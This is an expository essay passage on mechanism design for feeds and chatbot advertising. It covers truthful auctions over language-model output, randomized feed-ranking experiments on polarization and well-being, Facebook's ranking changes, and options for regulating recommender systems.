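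In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a similar result for voting. Suppose people may rank three or more options in any order, each option can win, and the rule always picks one winner without using chance. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting, the rule must always pick the same person's favorite. A rule for a language model avoids this result if it follows the preference of a person drawn at random or holds a separate vote on each question, but both methods ignore how strongly people feel.

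Operators have a few ways to recover some of the lost benefit:

- They can check reports. The city could inspect homes, but taking the heater back from a liar is no deterrent to Ana, who would have got nothing by telling the truth. It would need a further penalty, such as excluding her next winter.
- They can make people spend time. If Ben would queue for six hours and Ana for two, Ben gets the heater after waiting slightly more than two hours. Unlike a payment, those hours benefit nobody, and queues favour people with time to spare.
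- They can issue a currency that is good only inside the system. In 2005 the American charity network Feeding America began giving food banks such a currency to bid for donated food. A bank that spends heavily on cereal has less left for fruit, so its bids reveal what it needs most.

A feed could use the third method by giving each user ten "show me more of this" requests a month. The limit would make each request more informative than a like, which users can give without limit. The method works only when people want several things over time. If the heater were the only thing on offer, Ana and Ben would both bid everything they had.

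### Auctions over language-model output

Advertisers in a chatbot's answer may want to influence the wording as well as buy a slot, and several may want to influence the same sentence. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Duetting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) proposes an auction for each token, the word or fragment that a model produces at each step. Each advertiser supplies its own language model and a bid. One method averages the models' probabilities for the next token, weighted by the bids.

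Suppose an airline's model gives the next word "flight" a probability of 0.6 and a hotel's model gives it 0.1. If the two are averaged with their bids of 3 and 1 as weights, the combined probability is (3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.1)/4, or 0.475. If the airline doubles its bid, the probability rises to 0.53. Duetting and colleagues show that two natural conditions on incentives amount to requiring that a higher bid always move the output towards what the bidder prefers. This lets them define prices similar to those in a second-price auction. However, the reader doesn't bid, so a weighted average of the advertisers' models may produce text that is useless to the reader.

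The VCG rule can include the reader if the operator scores whole answers. Suppose the model has written three candidate answers to a question about a holiday, and the operator estimates how much each is worth to the reader.

| Answer | Airline | Hotel | Reader | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions neither | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Mentions both | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Promotes the airline | 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

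The second answer wins. The airline pays nothing, since the hotel and the reader would have chosen the same answer without it. The hotel pays 1, because without it the third answer would have won and given the airline and the reader a total of 8 instead of 7. As with the slot, the result depends on the values in the reader's column. An operator that entered 4 instead of 1 for the third answer would promote the airline.

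Because no operator can score every possible answer, *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) proposes a mechanism in which an existing model generates candidates. The mechanism favours those that advertisers value while keeping the result close to what the model would have said anyway. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for advertisers, and the output approaches the theoretical optimum as the number of candidates grows. Staying close to the original model protects readers only if its answers were good. *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues, 2024) instead describes an auction for places in segments of an answer, such as paragraphs. The auction maximises a sum of logarithms, which favours a more even division among advertisers. Both papers rely on proofs and simulated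 tests, which don't show how readers would respond to paid influence on a chatbot's advice.

### Wealth, collusion and budgets

The VCG rule assumes that people can pay what an item is worth to them. Boutilier and colleagues observe that using money as a common measure greatly simplifies comparisons between advertisers, but it favours Ana over Ben.

A designer can correct for this with welfare weights and still keep people honest. The operator chooses the outcome with the highest weighted total of bids, then divides each person's charge by their weight. If Ben's weight is 10 and Ana's is 1, his bid of €60 counts as 600 against her 400. He wins and pays 400/10, or €40. The weights have to come from information that people can't easily alter. If the city based them on self-reported income, Ana would have a reason to understate hers.

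Other welfare formulas are harder to combine with payments. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that if there are at least three possible outcomes and people may value them in any way, payments can make truthful reporting worthwhile only when the rule maximizes a weighted sum of people's values, with an optional fixed bonus or penalty for each outcome. The estimated cost to users in the slot example is a penalty of this kind. In such general settings, an operator that wants to use maximin or the Nash product must therefore accept some misreporting or get its information another way. It has more freedom in simpler settings, such as selling a single item.

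Bidders can also defeat the rule by colluding. Suppose one advertiser would pay 10 for two slots together, and two others value one slot each at 3. If everyone bids honestly, the first gets both slots. If the other two each bid 10, they win and neither pays anything because, judging by the bids, neither reduces the total value the others receive. The total value falls from 10 to 6. A single advertiser with two accounts can do the same, so the rule needs reliable identity checks. Reuters reports reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes describe how an advertiser banned from Meta could simply sign up again.

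Finally, VCG payments rarely sum to zero. In an advertising auction, the operator keeps the surplus as revenue. A city that wants to return the money has to be careful, because a runner-up who expects to receive the winner's payment will bid higher to increase it. When people trade with each other, the rule can run a deficit. If Ben owns the heater and would sell it for as little as €100, Ana pays €100 and Ben receives the €400 it is worth to her, so the city has to cover the remaining €300. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value and it is uncertain whether they should trade, no voluntary scheme can always produce the efficient trade without outside money.

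Payments to creators face the same limit. The backward rewarding scheme in the football example pays out €20 when every user has a creator, and the platform may not earn that much. It could cap its spending by dividing a fixed sum per user among the creators who serve that user, but that scheme drew all ten creators to football.

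## Testing a welfare objective on real users and keeping it in place

An operator that puts a welfare measure into its objective is predicting that people will be better off, and it can check that prediction with a randomised experiment. It gives the new ranking to some randomly chosen users, leaves the rest with the old one and compares the two groups. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues showed what a ranking selects, but measuring how a different ranking would affect people over weeks or months requires an experiment that changes the ranking.

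Researchers usually survey both groups before and after the change and calculate

effect = change in the treated group − change in the control group

Suppose that during a tense election campaign, satisfaction falls from 60 to 58 among users of the new feed and from 60 to 55 among everyone else. The effect of the new feed is +3 points, even though its users ended up less satisfied than they began.

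The operator also has to check that other parts of welfare haven't fallen. With too few participants, an experiment can easily find no statistically significant drop in sleep quality even when sleep has worsened. A better method is to decide beforehand how large a drop would be acceptable, then check that the confidence interval includes no larger drop. With a limit of 2 points, an estimated change of −0.5 passes if the interval runs from −1.2 to 0.2, but not if it runs from −4 to 3.

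Finally, the improvement has to last when every user gets the new ranking, and a small test doesn't show how people who write posts will respond to that. Suppose the ranking halves the reach of insulting posts. If 1% of users receive it, someone who writes such posts loses about 0.5% of their audience and has little reason to change. If all users receive it, the writer loses half their audience and may become more polite or find a new way to get around the ranking.

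### How outsiders change a feed

Researchers who don't work for a platform can rarely change its ranking, so they change what appears in volunteers' browsers, which doesn't require the platform's cooperation. Each volunteer installs an extension that intercepts the posts the platform sends and passes them to the researchers' server. The server scores the posts, then reorders, removes or adds some, and returns the new feed within a second or two.

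The largest of these experiments is by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They changed feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the US presidential election of November 2024. They chose three of their five algorithms through a competition among researchers and added two themselves:

- Uprank Bridging moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
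- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moves down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaces some political posts with ones in which people or groups take positions that readers wouldn't expect from their side.
- Diverse Approval replaces political posts with ones that a language model predicts both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable.
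- Add News inserts news on subjects that interest the user, from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the analysis covers the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and answered a survey. Dropping those who left in the first week shouldn't bias the comparison, because everyone kept their normal feed for at least 14 days after signing up. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. That loss is more serious, although people left at similar rates in every group.

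*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a shorter experiment with 1,256 volunteers on X. The details and results here come from its preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democratic norms, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. Participants saw their normal feed for three days. For the next week, a browser extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some of them, which cut their exposure to these posts by 91%. In a parallel experiment, other participants saw 23% more flagged posts.

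A third experiment removed posts outright. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) followed 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. For the treated group, the extension hid every post or comment that a classifier predicted at least a third of readers would call toxic. For some people in the control group, it hid a similar share of posts at random, so the researchers could separate the effect of hiding toxic posts from the effect of hiding posts in general.

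Extensions work on desktop computers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones. Stray and colleagues accepted only volunteers who said that at least 30% of their social media use was on a desktop, and even these people saw normal feeds on their phones. An extension can also reorder only the posts it has fetched, which in this case were the first few dozen. And it doesn't change how the volunteers' friends and the creators they follow behave.

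Researchers can avoid most of these limits by using Bluesky, a smaller network that lets anyone build a feed. William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election (Northwestern University, *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*). One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third, which they called "diversified extremity", ranked very frequent posters lower and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

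### Effects on political hostility

Both experiments on partisan feeling measured affective polarization, which is dislike of people who support the other party. For the main question, participants rated each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Piccardi and colleagues found that seeing fewer hostile posts for a week raised people's warmth towards the other party by 2.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), while seeing more of them lowered it by 2.5 points (0.17 to 4.79). The two results support each other because they come from separate groups of people and the effects are in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. But both intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be very small.

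Stray and colleagues found that polarization fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across all five algorithms. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points. They describe this as similar to the 2.1 points in the earlier experiment, but the two figures measure different things. Some of the 1.5 points came from participants feeling less warmth towards their own party, so their warmth towards the other party rose by less than 1.5 points. It is debatable whether people are better off for liking their own party less.

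The statistical evidence is also modest. The team planned ten main outcomes. If none of them had really changed and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test. But the estimates for all five algorithms pointed towards less polarization, and the team had committed in advance to using the average over all five as its comparison. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, while support for political violence and empathy with opponents didn't detectably change.

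Both teams compare their results with the long rise in American polarization, which makes a small change sound large. Polarization rose about 0.6 points a year, so a fall of 1.5 points reverses roughly two and a half years of it. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other methods, mostly single sessions such as a conversation or a video, reduced polarization by 5.4 points on average, though the reviewers questioned how long the reduction would last. A feed has a smaller effect, but it can apply that effect to every user for as long as the operator keeps the ranking.

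In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. People using the engagement ranking came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic posts and improved people's estimates of what others found acceptable.

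### Effects on well-being and experience

In the X experiment, participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 5 points less angry and nearly 4 points less sad, on a 100-point scale, while using the feed. A survey after the experiment found no lasting change in their emotions. Over a much longer period, Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, which they measured with a standard questionnaire about feeling cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life.

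They also asked whether, on each platform, people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, come across something that affected them badly, or seen content they thought was bad for the world. Experience became slightly worse on a combined index of these answers. The table gives both effects in standard deviations.

| Algorithm | Polarization | Quality of experience |
|---|---|---|
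| All five, averaged | −0.027 | −0.038 |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | No significant change |

Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarization, but it also worsened users' experience the most. An operator that tested only for polarization could have chosen it over an algorithm that did nearly as well without detectably worsening users' experience. The experiment was too small to distinguish the two algorithms reliably, so the operator would need to test both again.

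In the toxicity trial, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations when they hid toxic posts (standard error 0.05, implying a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.25). The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on one of the two scales rose by 12 percentage points. Symptoms were still higher twelve weeks after the start. Hiding posts at random had no such effect.

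The researchers' leading explanation for the harm is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Users can learn what people in their circle are talking about even from a friend's or political ally's rude post, and the filter removed such posts without a trace. The harm was larger among people who saw more posts from other ordinary users. It was 0.17 standard deviations for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 on Reddit, where people gather around subjects more than friendships. People also saw themselves less favourably, perhaps because they had fewer badly behaved strangers to compare themselves with.

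This is one working paper with 664 participants, and the loneliness explanation needs a separate test. The filter was also strict, hiding posts that two-thirds of readers might not have called toxic. Ranking such posts lower, as Stray and colleagues did, may do less harm than hiding them. Their much larger experiment found no effect on well-being. The two teams share some members and software but measured different things, and a questionnaire about feeling cheerful could miss a rise in clinical symptoms.

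Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also price the harm at about $158 per treated person. They value lost quality of life using the respondents' own incomes, so the same symptoms in a richer group would have produced a higher figure. An operator that put this price into an objective would repeat the choice that sent the heater to Ana.

The toxicity result matters for any welfare objective because few people would have expected it. An operator that used the share of toxic posts as its proxy for welfare would have seen the filter as a clear success.

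### Effects on engagement

Stray and colleagues subtitled their paper "Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement", but their engagement results differed by platform. Active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. The researchers don't know why. The result for X shows that a platform's existing ranking may not maximise even the time people spend there, so an operator may be able to improve welfare without reducing that time.

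These changes are small. Participants in the experiment on hostile posts had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, and 0.32 minutes is less than 1% of that. A company that earns money from every minute would still notice a 1% change.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and suggest that any true effect would be small, but their experiment didn't measure engagement precisely enough to establish this. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. These differences could be due to chance, but an operator would consider them large if they were real.

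On Bluesky, the engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. After the election, people using the diversified feed enjoyed the platform more than those using the engagement feed. However, the researchers built the engagement feed themselves to resemble those of large platforms, and it is unlikely to hold people's attention as well as one a company has tuned for years. Bluesky's users also lean left, which limits how far the results apply to other platforms.

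### The null results of 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. They gave some users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts for others, and showed a third group less content from like-minded sources. The feeds changed a great deal, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says it thinks the main reason is that those experiments tested different changes. A chronological feed shows hostile and friendly posts alike, as long as they are new. Showing people more posts from the other side also does little to reduce hostility if those posts are insulting. The newer algorithms selected posts by how they discuss politics, which is closer to the supposed cause of the hostility.

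Another explanation is that turning an algorithm off doesn't undo its earlier effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed shifted towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). People who moved the other way didn't shift back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off.

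This is a good reason to doubt that the 2020 results prove algorithms have no political effect. But it doesn't explain the polarization results, because Gauthier and colleagues found no change in polarization in either direction.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* notes that Facebook also changed its normal ranking during the experiment, taking temporary emergency measures after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. For part of the study, the control group was therefore using an algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual. This mainly affects the findings about exposure to misinformation, and is less likely to explain why the experiment found no effect on attitudes.

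The effects may also have been too small to detect. By a common rule of thumb, each of two groups needs about 16/d² people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. For an effect of 0.027, that is about 22,000 people per group. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers reduces this to about 8,000. An experiment that is very large by social science standards can therefore still fail to detect the effect that Stray and colleagues report.

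The most convincing explanation for the different polarization results is that the newer experiments targeted hostile content directly. But nobody has run the old and new algorithms side by side on Facebook with the same survey, so the question remains open.

### Modelling a change for everyone

No outsider can give a whole country a new feed to see what happens. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, simulate it instead. Their model describes how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. For each user and each account, it calculates

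expected retweets = posts viewed × share of views going to the account × chance of retweeting a viewed post

The recommendation algorithm determines the middle term. In the model, an account's share of views depends on how much similar users like it and on its posting frequency raised to a power γ. If two accounts post 100 and 25 times a month and similar users like them equally, the busier one gets 80% of their combined views when γ is 1. Its share falls to 67% when γ is 0.5, because the square roots of 100 and 25 are 10 and 5.

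Pisani and colleagues fitted the model to each month's data, then changed its settings to represent four interventions. Prebunking shows people short videos about manipulation techniques. Accuracy prompts remind people to consider whether a post is true. The other two are a chronological feed and a ranking the researchers designed, which gives less advantage to accounts that post a lot and relies less on the tastes of very similar users.

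In the table, attention diversity is the share of the accounts that a user's retweets are effectively spread across. Segregation measures how far the accounts' audiences split into separate groups.

| Intervention, applied to everyone | Retweets per user per month | Attention diversity | Segregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prebunking | −1.6 | −0.001 | About the same |
| Accuracy prompts | −0.3 | −0.0002 | About the same |
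| Chronological feed | −1.5 | +0.012 | −0.11 |
| Designed ranking | +3.8 | +0.001 | −0.01 |

With about 80 accounts in the data each month, a 0.012 rise in diversity means each user effectively spreads their retweets over one more account. The designed ranking raises engagement but brings only about a tenth of the chronological feed's other benefits.

Trials on individuals would suggest a different order. Prebunking and accuracy prompts have had measurable effects on the people who received them, while switching to a chronological feed has had no detectable effect on polarization. The model reverses this order mainly because it measures segregation, a property of the whole network that surveys of separate individuals can't detect. Prebunking and accuracy prompts also apply only to content from unreliable sources, which made up 99 of the 583 accounts, whereas a new ranking affects all of them.

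The model's assumptions also account for some of the result. It represents the chronological feed by dropping the preferences that concentrate attention on a user's favourites, so diversity rises almost automatically. It also assumes that users never start retweeting a new account and that politicians and outlets post as before. Gauthier and colleagues found that an algorithm changes whom people follow, but the model leaves this effect out. The result therefore describes a switch to a new feed for all users, with no change in behaviour in response.

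Reducing segregation doesn't necessarily increase welfare, because two audiences may be separate simply because one reads about Milan and the other about Naples. The model is most useful for choosing which rankings to test in a field experiment, especially one that gives the same feed to whole cities or groups of friends.

Stray and colleagues expect their algorithms to have larger effects when everyone uses them, because users who became less hostile would share less hostile content and creators would have reason to write for a broader audience. But creators can also learn to imitate whatever a classifier rewards, for example by adding a compassionate sentence to an insult. As happened at Facebook, such responses can defeat a ranking's original purpose.

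### Two changes at Facebook

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions", mainly among friends and family. He said that research linked such interactions to well-being, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal used internal documents copied by a former employee, Frances Haugen, to describe how the objective worked. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned thirty. Multipliers gave more weight to interactions between people who knew each other.

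Before multipliers, these weights give 300 points to a post with 10 long comments and 200 points to one with 200 likes. An argument can easily produce 10 long comments. According to the Journal, Facebook's researchers concluded that the change was rewarding outrage, and publishers and political parties were adapting to it. One Polish party told the company that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative.

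Staff proposed several corrections, including removing a term that boosted posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook removed it for political and health content, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg didn't want to go further if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions. By then, the company was treating the proxy as the goal. Facebook told the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed, which is true but doesn't address the finding about its weights.

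In the other case, Facebook began with a better measure. It asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. It trained a model to predict these ratings and tested a ranking that demoted posts predicted to be rated bad. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that the test reduced such content but also reduced how often people opened Facebook. The team then tried a weaker demotion, which left more of these posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce visits, and Facebook approved it.

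Facebook was in effect minimising harm on the condition that visits did not fall. This condition was extreme, since no reduction in harm could make up for a detectable loss of visits. There is a reasonable case for some limit, because someone who leaves Facebook for a worse app gains nothing, and a company that loses its users can't help them. But people may also visit less because they are less hooked, and in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues that can raise their welfare. To find out which was happening, Facebook would have needed to ask people who visited less whether they were glad of it.

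An operator could guard against this kind of retreat by writing down its launch rule before a test. For example, it could promise to adopt any ranking that cuts disliked posts by at least 10% while reducing visits by no more than 1%. It could also leave a small random group on the old ranking for years and publish the difference between the groups every quarter, so that later changes that weakened the objective would show up in the figures. Neither step is binding if the company is free to abandon it.

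### Competition, liability and audit

Users who want a better feed could move to another platform, but they would usually have to leave their friends and followers behind. Open networks reduce this problem. Members of the Prosocial Ranking team are building GreenEarth, open-source software for making feeds on the technology behind Bluesky. People who use it could switch to one of the tested algorithms and keep their accounts.

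Choice works less well when the benefits go to other people. If Ana picks a feed that makes her less hostile, her political opponents gain, while she may find the feed slightly duller or more upsetting. She might reasonably choose the engagement feed instead, and if millions of people do the same, everyone lives with more hostility.

Liability would make operators pay for harm. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from most claims over what their users post, so recent lawsuits have targeted product design instead. Courts have disagreed about whether the law covers ranking. In 2024, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a claim proceed that TikTok had recommended a lethal "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl. In 2025, another in Richmond rejected a claim about Facebook's ranking of extremist posts. In March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube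 negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child.

Lawsuits work well for severe injuries to identifiable people. They can do little about a ranking that makes a hundred million people slightly more hostile, because nobody can prove a loss worth suing over. Lawsuits may also discourage testing. Facebook knew about the side effects of its 2018 change because its staff studied them, and those studies later became evidence against the company. Legal protection for tests that an operator publishes promptly would weaken this incentive to avoid testing.

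An auditor would need to see the weights, the metrics managers use to approve changes, and the results of tests they rejected, as well as the code, to tell whether an operator still follows its criterion. A public statement about putting users first would have been consistent with both versions of Facebook's demotion test.

### European and American rules

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to regulating the objective of a feed. As Pisani and colleagues explain, it requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their recommender systems pose to civic discourse. The act requires yearly independent audits and allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. It also gives researchers a right to request data, but enforcement of that right has been slow.

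None of these duties specifies a welfare criterion. A platform decides which risks it has found and what to do about them, and the European Commission can then object. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the act through addictive design, including endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. TikTok disputed this. The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors ask platforms to consider making the option without profiling the default for minors. Its work programme for 2026 included a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act that would address addictive design more generally.

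The United States has no comparable federal law, but New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent agrees. The laws define such a feed roughly as one that selects posts using information about the user or the user's device. In September 2025, New York's attorney general published draft rules for carrying out the state's law, and a federal appeals court declined to block most of California's.

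These American laws and the European option without profiling prescribe a procedure rather than a welfare outcome, so they would allow a chronological feed full of insults and restrict a personalised feed that maximised a teenager's own considered satisfaction. Their advantage is that an inspector can check compliance without measuring anyone's welfare. The evidence that chronological feeds improve welfare is mixed. A chronological feed reduced outrage on Bluesky but had no detectable effect on polarization in the 2020 experiments or on X.

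The effect of such an option also depends on how many people use it and who they are. In the simulations by Pisani and colleagues, giving the chronological feed to a random 10% of users reduced segregation in 86% of runs. People who choose the feed themselves aren't a random group, and those most drawn to hostile content may be the least likely to choose it, so making it the default would reach many more of them.

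### Whether a regulator should fix the criterion

A law could go further and require every large feed to maximise a particular measure of welfare, such as satisfaction on reflection or low polarization. One objection is that the evidence isn't yet strong enough to support such a law. An order in 2024 to hide toxic posts would have had wide support, but if the toxicity trial's findings are right, it would have made many users more anxious and depressed. The same ranking also has different effects on Facebook, X and Reddit, so one rule could help users on one platform and hurt them on another.

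Political control is a more serious worry. Whoever defines "hostile" or "constructive" content influences which arguments people see, and a government could define criticism of itself as divisive. Control of even a fair criterion can pass to a new government at the next election, as happened with the American income weights. Choosing how to measure these qualities also involves a lot of discretion. Stray and colleagues had to remove one of their own measures because it mostly detected long comments.

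American constitutional law is also an obstacle to requiring platforms to adopt a welfare objective. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a platform expresses itself when it chooses posts according to its own content standards, but did not decide whether this also applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A state may therefore have more room to restrict ranking based purely on engagement than to tell a platform which values to promote instead.

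Supporters of regulation can answer that when operators set the objective, unelected engineers still choose which arguments people see. Like pollution, hostility between citizens harms some people who never agreed to it, and governments regulate pollution without a complete theory of welfare. This is a strong argument for some public role but a weaker one for a single compulsory formula, because a regulator can measure sulphur in the air far more reliably than hostility in a feed.

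A regulator could instead require large operators to state their criterion, test major changes against it and a short list of possible harms, and publish the results, including results for rankings they rejected. Operators would still choose their objective, and outsiders could see the harms and lost benefits of each choice. The main weakness is that an operator could state a criterion that is easy to meet. Requiring every operator to include a few common measures, such as symptoms of anxiety and depression in a random sample of users, would make that harder, and the regulator could revise the list as evidence accumulates.
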